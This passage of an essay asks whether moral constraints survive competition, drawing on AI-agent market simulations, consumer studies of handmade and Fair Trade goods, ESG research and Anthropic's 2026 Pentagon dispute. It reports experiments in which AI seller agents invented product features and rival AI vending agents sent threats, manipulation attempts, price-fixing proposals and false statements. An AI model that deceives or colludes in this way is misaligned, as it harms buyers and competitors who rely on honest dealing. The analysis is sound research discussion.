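Reputation runs from 0 to 1, and sellers face no penalty while complaints stay below a tolerance of about 7.5 per cent. For the same excess complaints, a seller with a reputation of 1 loses 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation of 0. The 3.6 in that multiple (1 + 3.6) comes from an assumption about how much less closely buyers examine trusted sellers, and the operator of a real marketplace would have to estimate it.

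The AI sellers responded to falling ratings only when prompted. When a seller's rating fell, the system added a note reminding it to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have reduced them. With the note, sellers on all the models tested invented far fewer features. Sellers in a comparison group whose ratings never suffered kept inventing them. Yang and colleagues attribute the change to self-interest rather than obedience.

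On that interpretation, the sellers had not acquired a side constraint against lying and would lie again without the penalty. The experiment still supports the earlier argument that sanctions can reduce the continuing cost of honesty, but the buyers were simulated, and the experimenters set how willing they were to complain.

Visible reputations are not always enough to keep a market in order. One simulation in *Agent Bazaar* (2026) is a "lemon market", where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. The market displayed reputations, but the test added more and more false identities, and AI agents failed to keep order by themselves. A seller who can return under a new name has little reason to protect the old one's reputation. Each setting ran only three times, so the result is suggestive at best.

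Dealing with the same competitors for a long time is not enough to keep AI agents honest either. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20 simulations in which AI agents ran rival vending machines at the same location for a year. The agents had instructions to make a profit but none about how to treat each other. Of the 2,583 emails they exchanged, 12.6 per cent contained a threat, a manipulation attempt, a proposal to fix prices or, most often, a false statement of fact.

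An agent that had just received such an email had 1.65 times the odds of sending one. For an agent that would otherwise misbehave in one email out of eight, this means misbehaving in about one in five. Agents running low on stock had 1.58 times the odds, which resembles the finding about the losers of the guessing game. These are correlations, and the agents were not randomly assigned to run low on stock.

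Models that earned more when running a machine alone were neither more nor less likely to send such emails. This result compares models, so it doesn't show whether an agent earned more in a given year by lying. It is evidence against the idea that a capable business agent must be dishonest.

The price-fixing emails also show a limit of reputation systems, which reward whatever the raters want. An agent proposed charging $2.50 for standard snacks and $3 for water, so that no one would undercut the others. If the agents rated each other as partners, one that kept such a bargain would earn an excellent rating, and the customers who paid the higher prices could not rate it. Yang and colleagues' system likewise depends on buyers who feel cheated, so it would not catch an accountant who helps her clients evade tax.

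### Populations in which agents can die out

To test whether honest types disappear, an experiment needs a population in which the unsuccessful drop out and the successful multiply. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built one in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, although they studied accuracy, not honesty. Twenty AI agents answered the same multiplication problem in each of 25 rounds. They all used the same underlying model and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a copy of one of the five most profitable agents replaced it, with slightly rewritten instructions.

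Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the other market, errors were free, but agents paid one unit for every token, or fragment of a word, they wrote. An agent that wrote the initial average of 309 tokens per answer went bankrupt in the fifth round. Accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent as agents instructed to be silent replaced those that showed their working.

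Nobody told the agents how the market paid, and they had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not have decided to cut corners for profit. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which they removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent in that version, though with ten runs this could have been chance. So the rewriting of instructions did not cause the collapse. In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for words, every surviving agent descended from one founder.

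Accuracy disappeared because the market charged agents for the words they needed to work out an answer, not because it penalised accuracy itself. A process value may be lost in the same way. A potter who works by hand can fail even if no customer dislikes handmade pots, provided that her hours cost money and nobody pays extra for them. Honesty would be at risk wherever it takes time, such as when a seller has to check a claim before making it. However, the experiment used one model and one kind of sum, and selection was extremely harsh, with about a tenth of the population going bankrupt every round in the market that charged for words.

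Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, simulated eight AI agents living as hunter-gatherers, who could collect plants, hunt, share food, talk, rob, fight and reproduce. Two were "universal" and cared about everyone, two were "reciprocal" and cared about those who cared for others in return, two cared only about their kin, and two were selfish. Children inherited their parents' type. The table shows in how many runs each type still had living members after 80 steps. More than one type could survive in the same run.

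| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| **Scarce food** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Less time to talk** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Types hidden** | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that selection favours cooperation and strongly disfavours selfishness. Across all 20 runs, universal agents survived in 12 and selfish ones in 4, a difference that would be unusual if the two types were equally fit. The results for single settings are much weaker, because with four runs a three-to-one result would be quite likely by chance. In the baseline, selfish agents survived as often as reciprocal ones. The kin-focused type's success in the baseline is better supported, because it was also the most common survivor when the researchers repeated the baseline with two other models.

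Most surprisingly, universal agents survived in every run in which agents could not see each other's types. In the earlier models of hidden preferences, unconditional cooperators always lose to selfish players. Those models assume that strangers meet once, whereas these agents lived together, remembered what others had done and hunted better in groups. Selfish agents soon gave themselves away by attacking others. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a cooperative neighbour for a selfish one and refused to work with it, a mistake universal agents never made.

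Zhou and colleagues infer that unconditional kindness does best when judging others takes a lot of effort. Their figures support this only in part, because reciprocal agents survived more often than universal ones when there was less time to talk. The simulation was also set up to favour cooperation, since large animals were hard to hunt alone. It had no equivalent of the tourist who buys once and never returns.

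Neither simulation could have detected a small continuing cost. In the earlier example of 20 firms, a cost of 0.5 per cent changed the honest type's chance of taking over so little that an experimenter would need more than 12,000 runs to have a good chance of noticing the difference. With a population of 2,000, a handful of runs would be enough, but each would have to last over a thousand generations for the honest type to all but vanish. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents competed for 25 rounds, and Zhou and colleagues' for 80 steps.

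## Buyers' behaviour: is there a lasting market for human-made goods?

A potter who works by hand needs customers who will pay for the extra hours. Suppose a factory mug costs 5 to make and sells for 6, while hers costs 14, mostly because of her time. If customers see the two mugs as the same product, she has to sell at 6 and loses 8 on each. But if some will pay 18 for a mug they know she made by hand, she earns 4 on each. The factory cannot win those customers by cutting its price, because they want a handmade mug.

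Her process value therefore has no continuing cost as long as the premium (12 in this example) covers her extra cost (9). She does not have to match the factory's costs.

### Why buyers might care who made a thing

Experimenters can test whether buyers value an object's origin by describing the same object in two ways. In *Art and authenticity*, Newman and Bloom (2012) presented people with hypothetical cases in which someone duplicated an original object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture. According to a summary in The Psychologist, people value an original partly because it is the product of a unique creative act and partly because the artist touched it. A potter who makes two thousand similar mugs a year touches each one, but making each one is not much of a unique creative act.

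In four studies, Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer (2015), in *The Handmade Effect*, found that people were more attracted to products described as handmade than to those described as machine-made, largely because handmade products seemed to "contain love". People preferred handmade gifts for those they loved but not for more distant acquaintances, and paid more for handmade products when they wanted to express love than when they wanted the best-performing product. *The Mind in the Object*, a set of studies on how people value human expression in objects, reports that its proposed mechanism raised the value of symbolic objects but not of functional or purely aesthetic ones. On this evidence, a potter can charge a higher premium for handmade work on a christening cup than on a set of cereal bowls.

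Scarcity is another part of the appeal. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas describes an experiment in which people bid for art prints. They bid 44 per cent more for a human-made print when it was the only copy than when there were many, but only 21 per cent more for an AI-generated one. Imas attributes this difference to people assuming that an AI could always make another. If customers pay partly to own what others lack, the premium will shrink as more potters open workshops, so it can support a niche more easily than a whole industry.

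### What people say and what they pay

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), a survey about creative work, 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for a human-made piece than for an AI-generated one. The respondents did not have to pay, however, and experiments with real money have given much weaker results.

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans the first part of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half learned that an AI had written it, and the others believed that it was Brown's. Those who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower and found it less authentic. Before rating it, all readers had said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending. The experimenters drew the price at random afterwards, so nobody could gain by misstating what the ending was worth to them.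 The two groups' average offers differed by 0.2 cents, or about 1 per cent. Even among the 36.6 per cent who said they would pay more for human writing, the label made almost no difference to the offers.

The experiment could have missed a small premium, since its margin of error includes effects of up to 0.18 standard deviations. Readers also made their offers midway through the story, a point that someone who avoids AI fiction altogether would never have reached.

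Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, went further by selling human and AI designs in the same market. Amateurs and professionals designed simple computer games by giving an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions. For the competing games, another AI wrote a single instruction and no human took part. Buyers, spending their own bonuses, offered an average of 47 cents to play one of the AI's games for about a minute and 37 cents to play one of the amateurs'. Games by the 180 professionals, who included graphic designers and game developers, also sold for less than the AI's. Before seeing the AI's idea, the professionals predicted that their games would sell for 17 cents more than the AI's.

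Telling buyers who had designed each game did not help the human designers. Buyers who did not know the designer valued the AI's games 6.8 cents more than the human-designed ones, and buyers who did know valued them 6.0 cents more. The gap between these two figures could easily be due to chance. The buyers who were told later recalled the designer correctly for 92.8 per cent of the games, so they had noticed the information.

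These are the best data so far on whether buyers pay for human involvement as such, and they are discouraging. They may be less relevant to pottery, because a "human-designed" game in this market was one for which a person had typed a few messages while a machine wrote the code, and the games were not bought as presents for loved ones. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people valued art by humans working with AI less than art by humans alone, though more than art by AI alone. A maker who uses a machine for part of the work may therefore lose part of any premium for human-made goods.

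Collectors with far more money at stake have bought art that openly relied on AI. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) reports that an auction called Augmented Intelligence raised $728,784, including $277,200 for a work by Refik Anadol. But Anadol is well known, so the buyer may have paid for his name and cared little about his method. The sale shows that AI does not always destroy a work's value, but it included no comparable works made without AI, so it cannot be used to measure a premium for human-made art.

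### Fair Trade coffee in 26 shops

Buyers can also reward a seller for observing a side constraint. The Fair Trade label certifies that farmers received a guaranteed minimum price and that nobody used forced or child labour. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, tested the label in 26 shops of an American grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. They marked the bins of two popular coffees, both already Fair Trade certified, with either the Fair Trade label or a similar-looking label that showed only the brand name. After four weeks, each shop switched to the other label.

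Sales of the two coffees were about 10 per cent higher with the Fair Trade label. The extra sales could easily pay for the better treatment of farmers, since the certified premium over the market price was only 20 cents on a pound of coffee that sold for $11 or $12. Suppose a supplier makes $4 on each pound before paying the premium. After paying it, the supplier makes $3.80 a pound, but selling 10 per cent more raises this to $4.18 for each pound it used to sell. If the other costs of certification are small, the supplier makes more money with the label.

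However, some of the extra sales replaced sales of unlabelled coffees on the same shelves. Total sales of loose coffee rose by only 1.6 per cent, which could have been chance. The shop therefore gained little, and a supplier would gain less from the label if all its competitors had one.

In a second test, the researchers raised the price of both labelled coffees by $1 a pound and told customers that the higher price supported Fair Trade. Sales of the more expensive coffee, a French roast, held steady, though this estimate is rough and a fall of up to 13 per cent would also fit the data. Judging by past sales, the same price rise without a label would normally have cut sales by about a third. Sales of the cheaper coffee fell by 30 per cent, and many of its buyers seem to have switched to the one other coffee that still cost $10.99.

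Hainmueller and colleagues set these results against a 2006 survey in which more than 75 per cent of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for Fair Trade. If that were true, adding the label at no extra cost should have greatly increased sales of the two coffees. Their sales rose by 10 per cent, but together they made up less than a fifth of loose coffee sales, so the increase came to less than 2 per cent of the total. Some shoppers no doubt preferred the taste of another coffee or never noticed the two-inch label, but most people who say they favour ethical goods evidently do not favour them enough to switch coffees. Around the time of the experiment, Fair Trade had a little over 3 per cent of the American retail coffee market.

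### When buyers cannot tell

The potter's premium also depends on customers believing her. If a rival passes off factory mugs as handmade, customers will pay only for the chance that a mug is genuine. Let h be the share of "handmade" mugs that really are. Customers who would pay 12 extra for a certain handmade mug will pay about 12h extra for a doubtful one, so the potter covers her extra cost of 9 only if

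h > 9 ÷ 12 = 75%

Fakers have no extra cost, so they profit whenever h is above zero, and each new faker lowers h. This can put genuine potters out of business even though customers still want what they make.

How easily this could happen with pictures depends on how well people recognise AI images. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test from late 2024 in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, was made by a human or by AI. The median score was 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

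Suppose a buyer correctly identifies 60 per cent of human-made pictures and 60 per cent of AI pictures. If half the pictures on sale are human-made, 60 per cent of those she takes for human-made are, which is below the 75 per cent in the potter's example. If cheap AI pictures grow to 90 per cent of the market, the figure falls to 14 per cent, although she is as good a judge as before. In the computer game experiment, buyers who did not know who had designed the games could not tell the AI's from the human designers'. On average, they gave the AI's games a 59 per cent chance of being human-designed and the human designers' games 58 per cent.

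People may be especially unreliable at judging whether a human made the works they most want to buy. Respondents judged their favourite picture to be human-made 76.6 per cent of the time, while other people judged the same pictures human-made 54.6 per cent of the time. The gap was similar for human-made and AI-generated favourites. Even among those most hostile to AI art, at least a third chose an AI-generated favourite that they believed a human had made. Chen and colleagues cannot say whether people assume a human made a picture because they enjoy it or enjoy it more because they think a human made it. In either case, buyers who rely on their own judgement will often pay extra for AI-generated work because they think a human made it.

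Certification can help, as it does with coffee, where inspectors visit the farms because shoppers cannot taste whether the farmer got a fair price. A potter can invite customers into the workshop, but an image file or a short story is harder to certify because it carries no reliable trace of how it was made.

### Baumol's cost disease

Even if customers can recognise handmade goods, machines keep making the alternatives cheaper. The economist William Baumol explained why work that does not speed up becomes relatively more expensive as the rest of the economy speeds up, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. A music teacher still needs an hour to give an hour's lesson, but her pay has to keep up with wages elsewhere or she will find another job. Lessons therefore become more and more expensive compared with factory goods.

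When factory goods become cheaper, teachers' share of spending depends on how buyers respond. Imagine an economy with 100 hours of work, each paid 20, in which an hour produces either one factory good or one lesson. People buy 50 of each. Then factory workers become ten times as productive. If both jobs still pay 20 an hour, a lesson still costs 20, but a good now costs 2. The table gives four possible responses, with total spending fixed at 2,000.

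| How people respond | Goods bought | Lessons bought | Lessons' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the change** | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| **They want one lesson with every good** | 91 | 91 | 91% |
| **They want no more than 100 goods** | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| **They spend half their money on each** | 500 | 50 | 50% |
| **They readily swap lessons for goods** | 909 | 9 | 9% |

In the last row, people treat lessons and goods as close substitutes. When lessons become ten times as expensive relative to goods, people buy a hundredth as many lessons per good as before. A handmade mug used only for drinking probably belongs in this row. Music lessons, nursing and christening cups are more likely to belong in higher rows.

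Baumol's mechanism can benefit people who use slow methods. In every row, the teacher earns as much per hour as a factory worker, and her pay buys ten times as many goods as before, although she teaches no faster. Where lessons keep their share of spending, teachers as a group also keep their share of income.

Imas expects something like the third row. He cites research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute more than 75 per cent of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. Farming employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent now, because once people can afford enough food, they spend extra income on other things. Imas thinks that once AI makes most goods cheap, spending will move to what he calls the relational sector, where a human's involvement is part of what the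 customer buys. He counts teaching, care, hospitality and craft in this sector.

His evidence is that rich households already spend this way. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much higher for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He also points to Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas. That decision reflects one company's judgment about its own shops, and it may have had other reasons.

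An economist who replied to the essay doubted that today's rich are a guide to tomorrow's average household. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Middle Ages. People have since become hundreds of times richer, yet almost none of their spending goes to performers, because inventors kept producing new things to buy. Imas answered that performers are too narrow an example, and that today's rich choose human services even though they can buy plenty of automated ones. He claims only that workers' share of total income will not fall to zero, not that it will stay at its present level.

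His answer is stronger if the rich have bought human teaching and care because they prefer a human to provide them. But they may have bought them because machines did these jobs badly, in which case demand will fall as machines improve. Conlon and Schwardmann separated these two motives among buyers of computer games and found no sign that buyers preferred a game because humans made it. Nobody has yet done the same for nursing or teaching, where the relationship matters more and a preference for a human is more plausible.

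### A niche and a share of power

Demand for human work also depends on who has money. Carlsmith, in the talk discussed earlier, is impatient with the idea that there will always be work for human priests and poets because everyone wants them. He points out that "everyone" means humans who can still pay. He thinks that in the long run humans will be uncompetitive at almost every kind of labour, and that only severe limits on competition, which he does not favour, could keep their labour important to the economy.

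He separates labour from the values that direct it. A parent who hires a security guard does not do the guarding, but the parent's concern for the children determines what the guard protects. In the same way, people could keep their influence by owning machines that work for them, even if nobody would hire a human. Conversely, potters could have full order books while they and their customers lose influence.

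Imagine a town whose residents spend 60 per cent of their income on each other's lessons, concerts and pots, and 40 per cent on food, power and machines from outside. Payments between residents do not make the town richer or poorer. To cover the other 40 per cent without using up its savings, the town has to sell things that outsiders want or earn income from land and shares it owns. If AI systems run the outside economy and have no use for handmade pots, the land and shares are the only source of outside income left. If they bring in only 30 per cent, the town will have to draw on its savings every year, and the potters will not notice until the savings run low.

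Baumol's mechanism does not protect the town either, because it keeps the potter's pay in line with other wages but not with the profits of whoever owns the machines. A factory owner can reinvest those profits in a second factory, while a potter can increase her output only by training apprentices who work as slowly as she does. Her income can rise every year while her share of all wealth falls.

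A premium may also only move the cost of a value from the seller to the buyer. Someone who pays an extra $1 for a pound of Fair Trade coffee every fortnight spends $26 a year that the seller would otherwise lose. If she would have spent that money on herself, she falls no further behind a rival who invests everything he can. If she would have invested it, people who care about farmers fall as far behind as a group as if the seller had covered the cost.

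A small market may be enough for a potter who only wants to go on working by hand, and if she has a pension or a rich spouse, she can do so even if no one buys her pots. Most of the game designers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were proud of their games, and 71.5 per cent were willing to pay for a personal link to one.

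## Company records: do firms that bind themselves survive and profit?

Few companies have outside income to cover the cost of a moral constraint, so they have to recover it from customers, workers or investors, or make do with less. Company accounts and share prices go back decades, so it should be possible to see how much they lose.

Most research, however, compares firms that behave well with firms that behave less well, and a firm can behave well either because it is profitable or because the firm has bound itself to do so. A supermarket that cared nothing for the climate would still put doors on its refrigerators to save money on electricity, and would take them off again if they began to cost it sales. Other firms bind themselves, making good conduct hard to abandon once it is no longer profitable. A public pledge does this only weakly, since the directors can withdraw it with some embarrassment.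 A purpose written into the company's charter lasts until the owners vote to remove it. A foundation that owns the company, under statutes that forbid a sale, may hold it to its purpose for generations.

Only the bound firm resembles the honest trader, because only it bears a continuing cost once good conduct stops paying.

### What the large reviews measure

Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh (2009), in *Does it pay to be good*, pooled 251 studies of how companies' social performance relates to their financial performance. The average correlation was 0.13 and the median 0.09. Weighting the studies gave 0.11, so a firm with an above-average social record has roughly a 53.5 per cent chance of an above-average financial record, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. The 106 studies from the latest decade found an even weaker relationship. Of the conditions that might have changed the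 result, only the exposure of a company's misdeeds made a marked difference.

Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship's *Does it pay to be good?* sums up a review of more than 200 such studies by saying that being good "doesn't hurt and it just might help". That is a fair reading if the worry is that decent conduct generally ruins companies. But firms choose which good practices to adopt, and most will choose the ones that pay. Suppose there are ten good practices, of which four raise a firm's yearly profit by 1 and six lower it by 1, from a starting profit of 100. A hundred firms might then look like this:

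| Kind of firm | Number of firms | Good practices adopted | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Careless: adopts one that pays** | 50 | 1 | 101 |
| **Opportunist: adopts all that pay** | 45 | 4 | 104 |
| **Bound: adopts all ten** | 5 | 10 | 98 |

The correlation between good practices and profit across these firms is 0.14, close to the average that Margolis and colleagues found. Yet the bound firms earn the least. I made up the numbers, so they show only that real bound firms could lose money despite a small positive correlation, not that they do.

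Combining more studies does not solve this problem, because pooling studies that share a flaw adds little. *ESG and Financial Performance* (Friede, Busch and Bassen, 2015) combined the results of more than 2,000 studies of ESG, the environmental, social and governance criteria by which investors rate companies. IR Impact's *Largest-ever analysis of ESG investment studies sees ‘well-founded’ relation to profit* quotes the paper's conclusion that ESG investing "pays financially" and that the effect is stable over time. That stability is hard to reconcile with the shrinking effect in the earlier review. Friede worked for an investment company, Deutsche Asset & Wealth Management, though that does not make the conclusion wrong.

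The most obvious shared flaw is reverse causation. Suppose every firm gives 1 per cent of last year's profit to local schools, and the gifts do nothing for business. Profitable firms tend to stay profitable, so the data will still show that firms that give more money earn more, year after year. Rich firms can also afford the staff who write policies and fill in the rating agencies' questionnaires.

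NYU Stern's *ESG and financial performance*, which reviews later research, attributes the financial gains from ESG to better risk management, more innovation and more efficient operations. Even a firm with no values would want to be more efficient. The review also finds that disclosing ESG information does not by itself improve financial performance.

### The dispute over a famous result

The best-known evidence that responsible firms outperform others comes from Eccles, Ioannou and Serafeim (2014), in *The Impact of Corporate Sustainability on Organizational Processes and Performance*. They matched 90 American companies that had adopted many environmental and social policies with 90 similar companies that had adopted few, and compared the two groups from 1993 to 2010. They concluded that the first group did significantly better on both stock market and accounting measures.

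After adjustment for common influences on share prices, the claimed gap in returns was 0.37 per cent a month when larger companies counted for more, and 0.18 per cent when all counted equally. At 0.37 per cent a month, an investor in the responsible group would have ended the 18 years with 2.2 times as much as an investor in the other. If the policies caused this, their continuing benefits far exceeded their continuing costs, and competition threatened responsible firms only if rivals copied them.

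King (2024), in *Do Sustainable Companies Have Better Financial Performance?*, tried to repeat the study by Eccles and colleagues and could not. They had reported that 88 of their 90 responsible firms had a close match in the same line of business. Using the same criteria, King found matches for nine on average. He could not identify the exact 90 firms, so he drew 400 possible versions of the group and matched each by four rules, some strict and some loose. None of the 1,600 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in share returns. In accounting profits, ten comparisons significantly favoured the responsible firms and 109 favoured the others. When he randomly shuffled which firms were labelled responsible, so that no real difference could exist, the results looked much the same.

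King also recalculated the original significance tests and found that the smaller of the two share-return gaps was not significant, although the paper had reported that it was. Eccles, Ioannou and Serafeim told the journal that they had left out the word "not", and they published an erratum (2025). King says they have also conceded that the published description of the matching did not fit the analysis they ran, and blamed an editing mistake. An Academy of Management notice lists a commentary by the three authors and a reply from King, so the argument was still going in 2026.

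The replication removes a reason to think that responsibility pays, but it doesn't show that responsibility costs nothing. About three-quarters of King's estimates of share returns favoured the responsible firms, but the estimates were very uncertain. With the strictest matching, his typical result was a gap of 0.41 per cent a month, or about 5 per cent a year, which he still could not distinguish from zero. A continuing cost of 0.5 per cent a year would be too small to detect in data like these.

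The study also cannot show whether responsible firms survive, because both groups included only firms that existed from 1993 to 2010. That rule excluded 194 of King's 630 companies, most of them because they had been founded too late or had merged, gone private or failed. The ratings also counted policies that a company could drop the following year, so the companies were not bound by them.

### Investors who refuse to own tobacco

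Share returns are a poor measure of how a company is doing, as "sin" stocks show. These are shares in companies that sell tobacco, alcohol or gambling, which some investors refuse to own on principle. Suppose such a company is expected to earn 10 a year indefinitely. If investors are content with 8 per cent a year, they will pay 125 for it. If many refuse to buy, the price has to fall, perhaps to 100, before the rest will hold all the shares. Anyone who buys at that price earns 10 per cent a year, though the company's profits are the same.

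The high return that benefits investors without scruples is bad for the company. If its shareholders expect at least 10 per cent on their money, it will turn down a factory that would earn 9, while a soap maker whose shareholders want 8 per cent would build it. The shunned company therefore grows more slowly. The reverse holds for a company that principled investors are eager to own. Its capital is cheap, which helps it grow, but its shares earn less.

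An investor who refuses to own sin stocks earns less. If she would otherwise have put all her money into them, she loses 2 per cent a year, and her wealth halves every 35 years relative to that of an investor who owns them. If she would have put in 5 per cent of her money, she loses only about 0.1 per cent a year. Her refusal raises these companies' cost of capital only if a great many other investors also refuse.

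High returns on sin stocks may come from steady profits and cautious spending rather than from investors shunning the companies. Tobacco companies, for example, have loyal customers and little need to build new factories, which could reward shareholders well whatever the product. If a soap maker with the same profits and equally modest plans earns its investors just as much, shunning has not changed the tobacco company's cost of capital, and investors can buy the soap maker instead without giving up any return. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to compare sin stocks with the stocks of other companies that have similar profits and spending.

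Direct evidence that good conduct makes capital cheaper is also weaker than it seemed. King (2025), in *Does corporate social responsibility increase access to finance?*, re-examined one of the most influential studies behind this claim and judged its finding unsound.

### Owners who will not sell

A stock market takeover can end a company's costly principle even when the company is in no danger of failing, has lost no customers, and no rival has undersold it. Suppose a company earns 8 a year because its directors refuse some legal business on principle, and would earn 10 if they accepted all of it. If investors pay ten times yearly profit, the company is worth 80 with the principle and 100 without it. A buyer can offer 90 and drop the principle, and both the buyer and the old shareholders gain 10.

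Ownership by a foundation blocks this route. Nonprofit foundations control some very large companies in northern Europe, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk. In *Response*, Eldar and Ørberg (2025) call Novo Nordisk arguably the crown jewel of the model, but they also describe nonprofit control as under stress on both sides of the Atlantic, citing turmoil at Novo Nordisk and the dispute over OpenAI's governance. They were replying to David Schröder and Steen Thomsen's study of the ESG performance of foundation-owned firms, and they stress the limits of ESG performance as a measure. An important limit here is that ESG ratings mostly record what a company does now, whereas a foundation is meant to determine what the company will keep doing even when it would prefer to stop.

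Survival would be a better test, but differences in company age can easily bias the comparison. Suppose 10 per cent of companies fail in each of their first five years and 3 per cent a year after that, and that founders hand a company to a foundation only once it has lasted five years. Foundation-owned companies will then fail at 3 per cent a year. If half of all other companies are under five years old, the failure rate among all those other companies will average 6.5 per cent a year. Foundation ownership will appear to cut the failure rate by more than half, even though it has no effect in this example. A fair comparison would match companies that had the same age and record of profit when one of them bound itself.

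The same caution applies to other binding forms. Certified B Corporations, companies that meet an outside body's social and environmental standards, have at least enough money and staff time to go through certification. Workers who take over a business may have picked one they knew to be sound or rescued one its owners were about to close, so the bias could run in either direction.

A bound firm may also survive but lose ground to its rivals. A foundation that insists on keeping a majority of the shares can sell fewer than half of them, which limits the money it can raise for expansion. Members of a cooperative that splits its profits equally gain nothing from doubling the size of the business if profit per member stays the same. Such firms could be safer than their rivals but grow more slowly. That is a success for a founder who wanted the firm to keep treating its workers well, but probably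 not for one who wanted to change how the whole industry treats its workers.

### A software company and the Department of War

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused a contract term its government demanded, and went to court over the consequences. The case is more direct evidence of what a company can lose by keeping a side constraint than any average across companies.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events in the appeal court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using its AI model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused two days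 later. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and on 6 March officials ordered its removal from the department within 180 days.

The department says it worries that the model might refuse to cooperate in the middle of an operation and that people might die as a result. Its evidence, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The worry is reasonable, because a commander has reason to prefer equipment that works whenever he has lawful authority to use it, though a person under surveillance has reason to prefer equipment that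 sometimes refuses.

In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation, finding that it violated the company's right to free speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The law in the California case covers risks from an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers risks from "any person", so the Washington court did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company cannot access the model once the department has it.

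That reasoning reverses the theory of commitment, in which a constraint that its owner cannot switch off is worth most to a partner who fears being cheated. The department feared a refusal, so a constraint built into the model was worse for it than a promise would have been. An accountant who will not help with tax evasion is in a similar position, but her clients merely go elsewhere, whereas the department could also stop its other suppliers from using Claude in their work for it. In the model of sanctions, honest traders punished cheats, but here the most powerful customer in the market penalised the company with the moral constraint.

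### How much the refusal cost

Anthropic estimates the damage at billions of dollars in lost business, in addition to harm to its reputation. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper report based on Reuters and Al Jazeera, notes that this is the company's own estimate and that no court has awarded it. Because Anthropic is suing over these losses, it has a motive to overestimate them.

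Even so, the loss is hard to find in the company's revenue. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter, 45 per cent more than in the second. These figures imply about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so quarterly revenue more than tripled in the six months after the designation. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but thezvi attributes that mainly to rivals' better models and customers' complaints about Anthropic's own.

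If the dispute had cost $3 billion in sales by the end of September, revenue for the nine months would have been about 9 per cent higher without it. At the third quarter's pace, the company added that much in three weeks. The loss would keep widening the gap with rivals only if the company needed those sales to pay for growth, and for now investors are paying for it. On 19 November the company raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public at $83 each, and the shares closed that day at $97.17.

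Anthropic's experience may not apply to other firms, because it was selling something that customers badly wanted, including the customer that had banned it. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC, the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. A small contractor with one large customer and ten competitors would not have had that protection, and the same refusal might have put it out of business.

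The dispute was still open in late November. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeal court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. On 20 November the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He said its terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which is broader than the two prohibitions in the court's account. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*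 (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company disclosed the dispute to investors as a risk before selling its shares.

### Limits that wait for rivals

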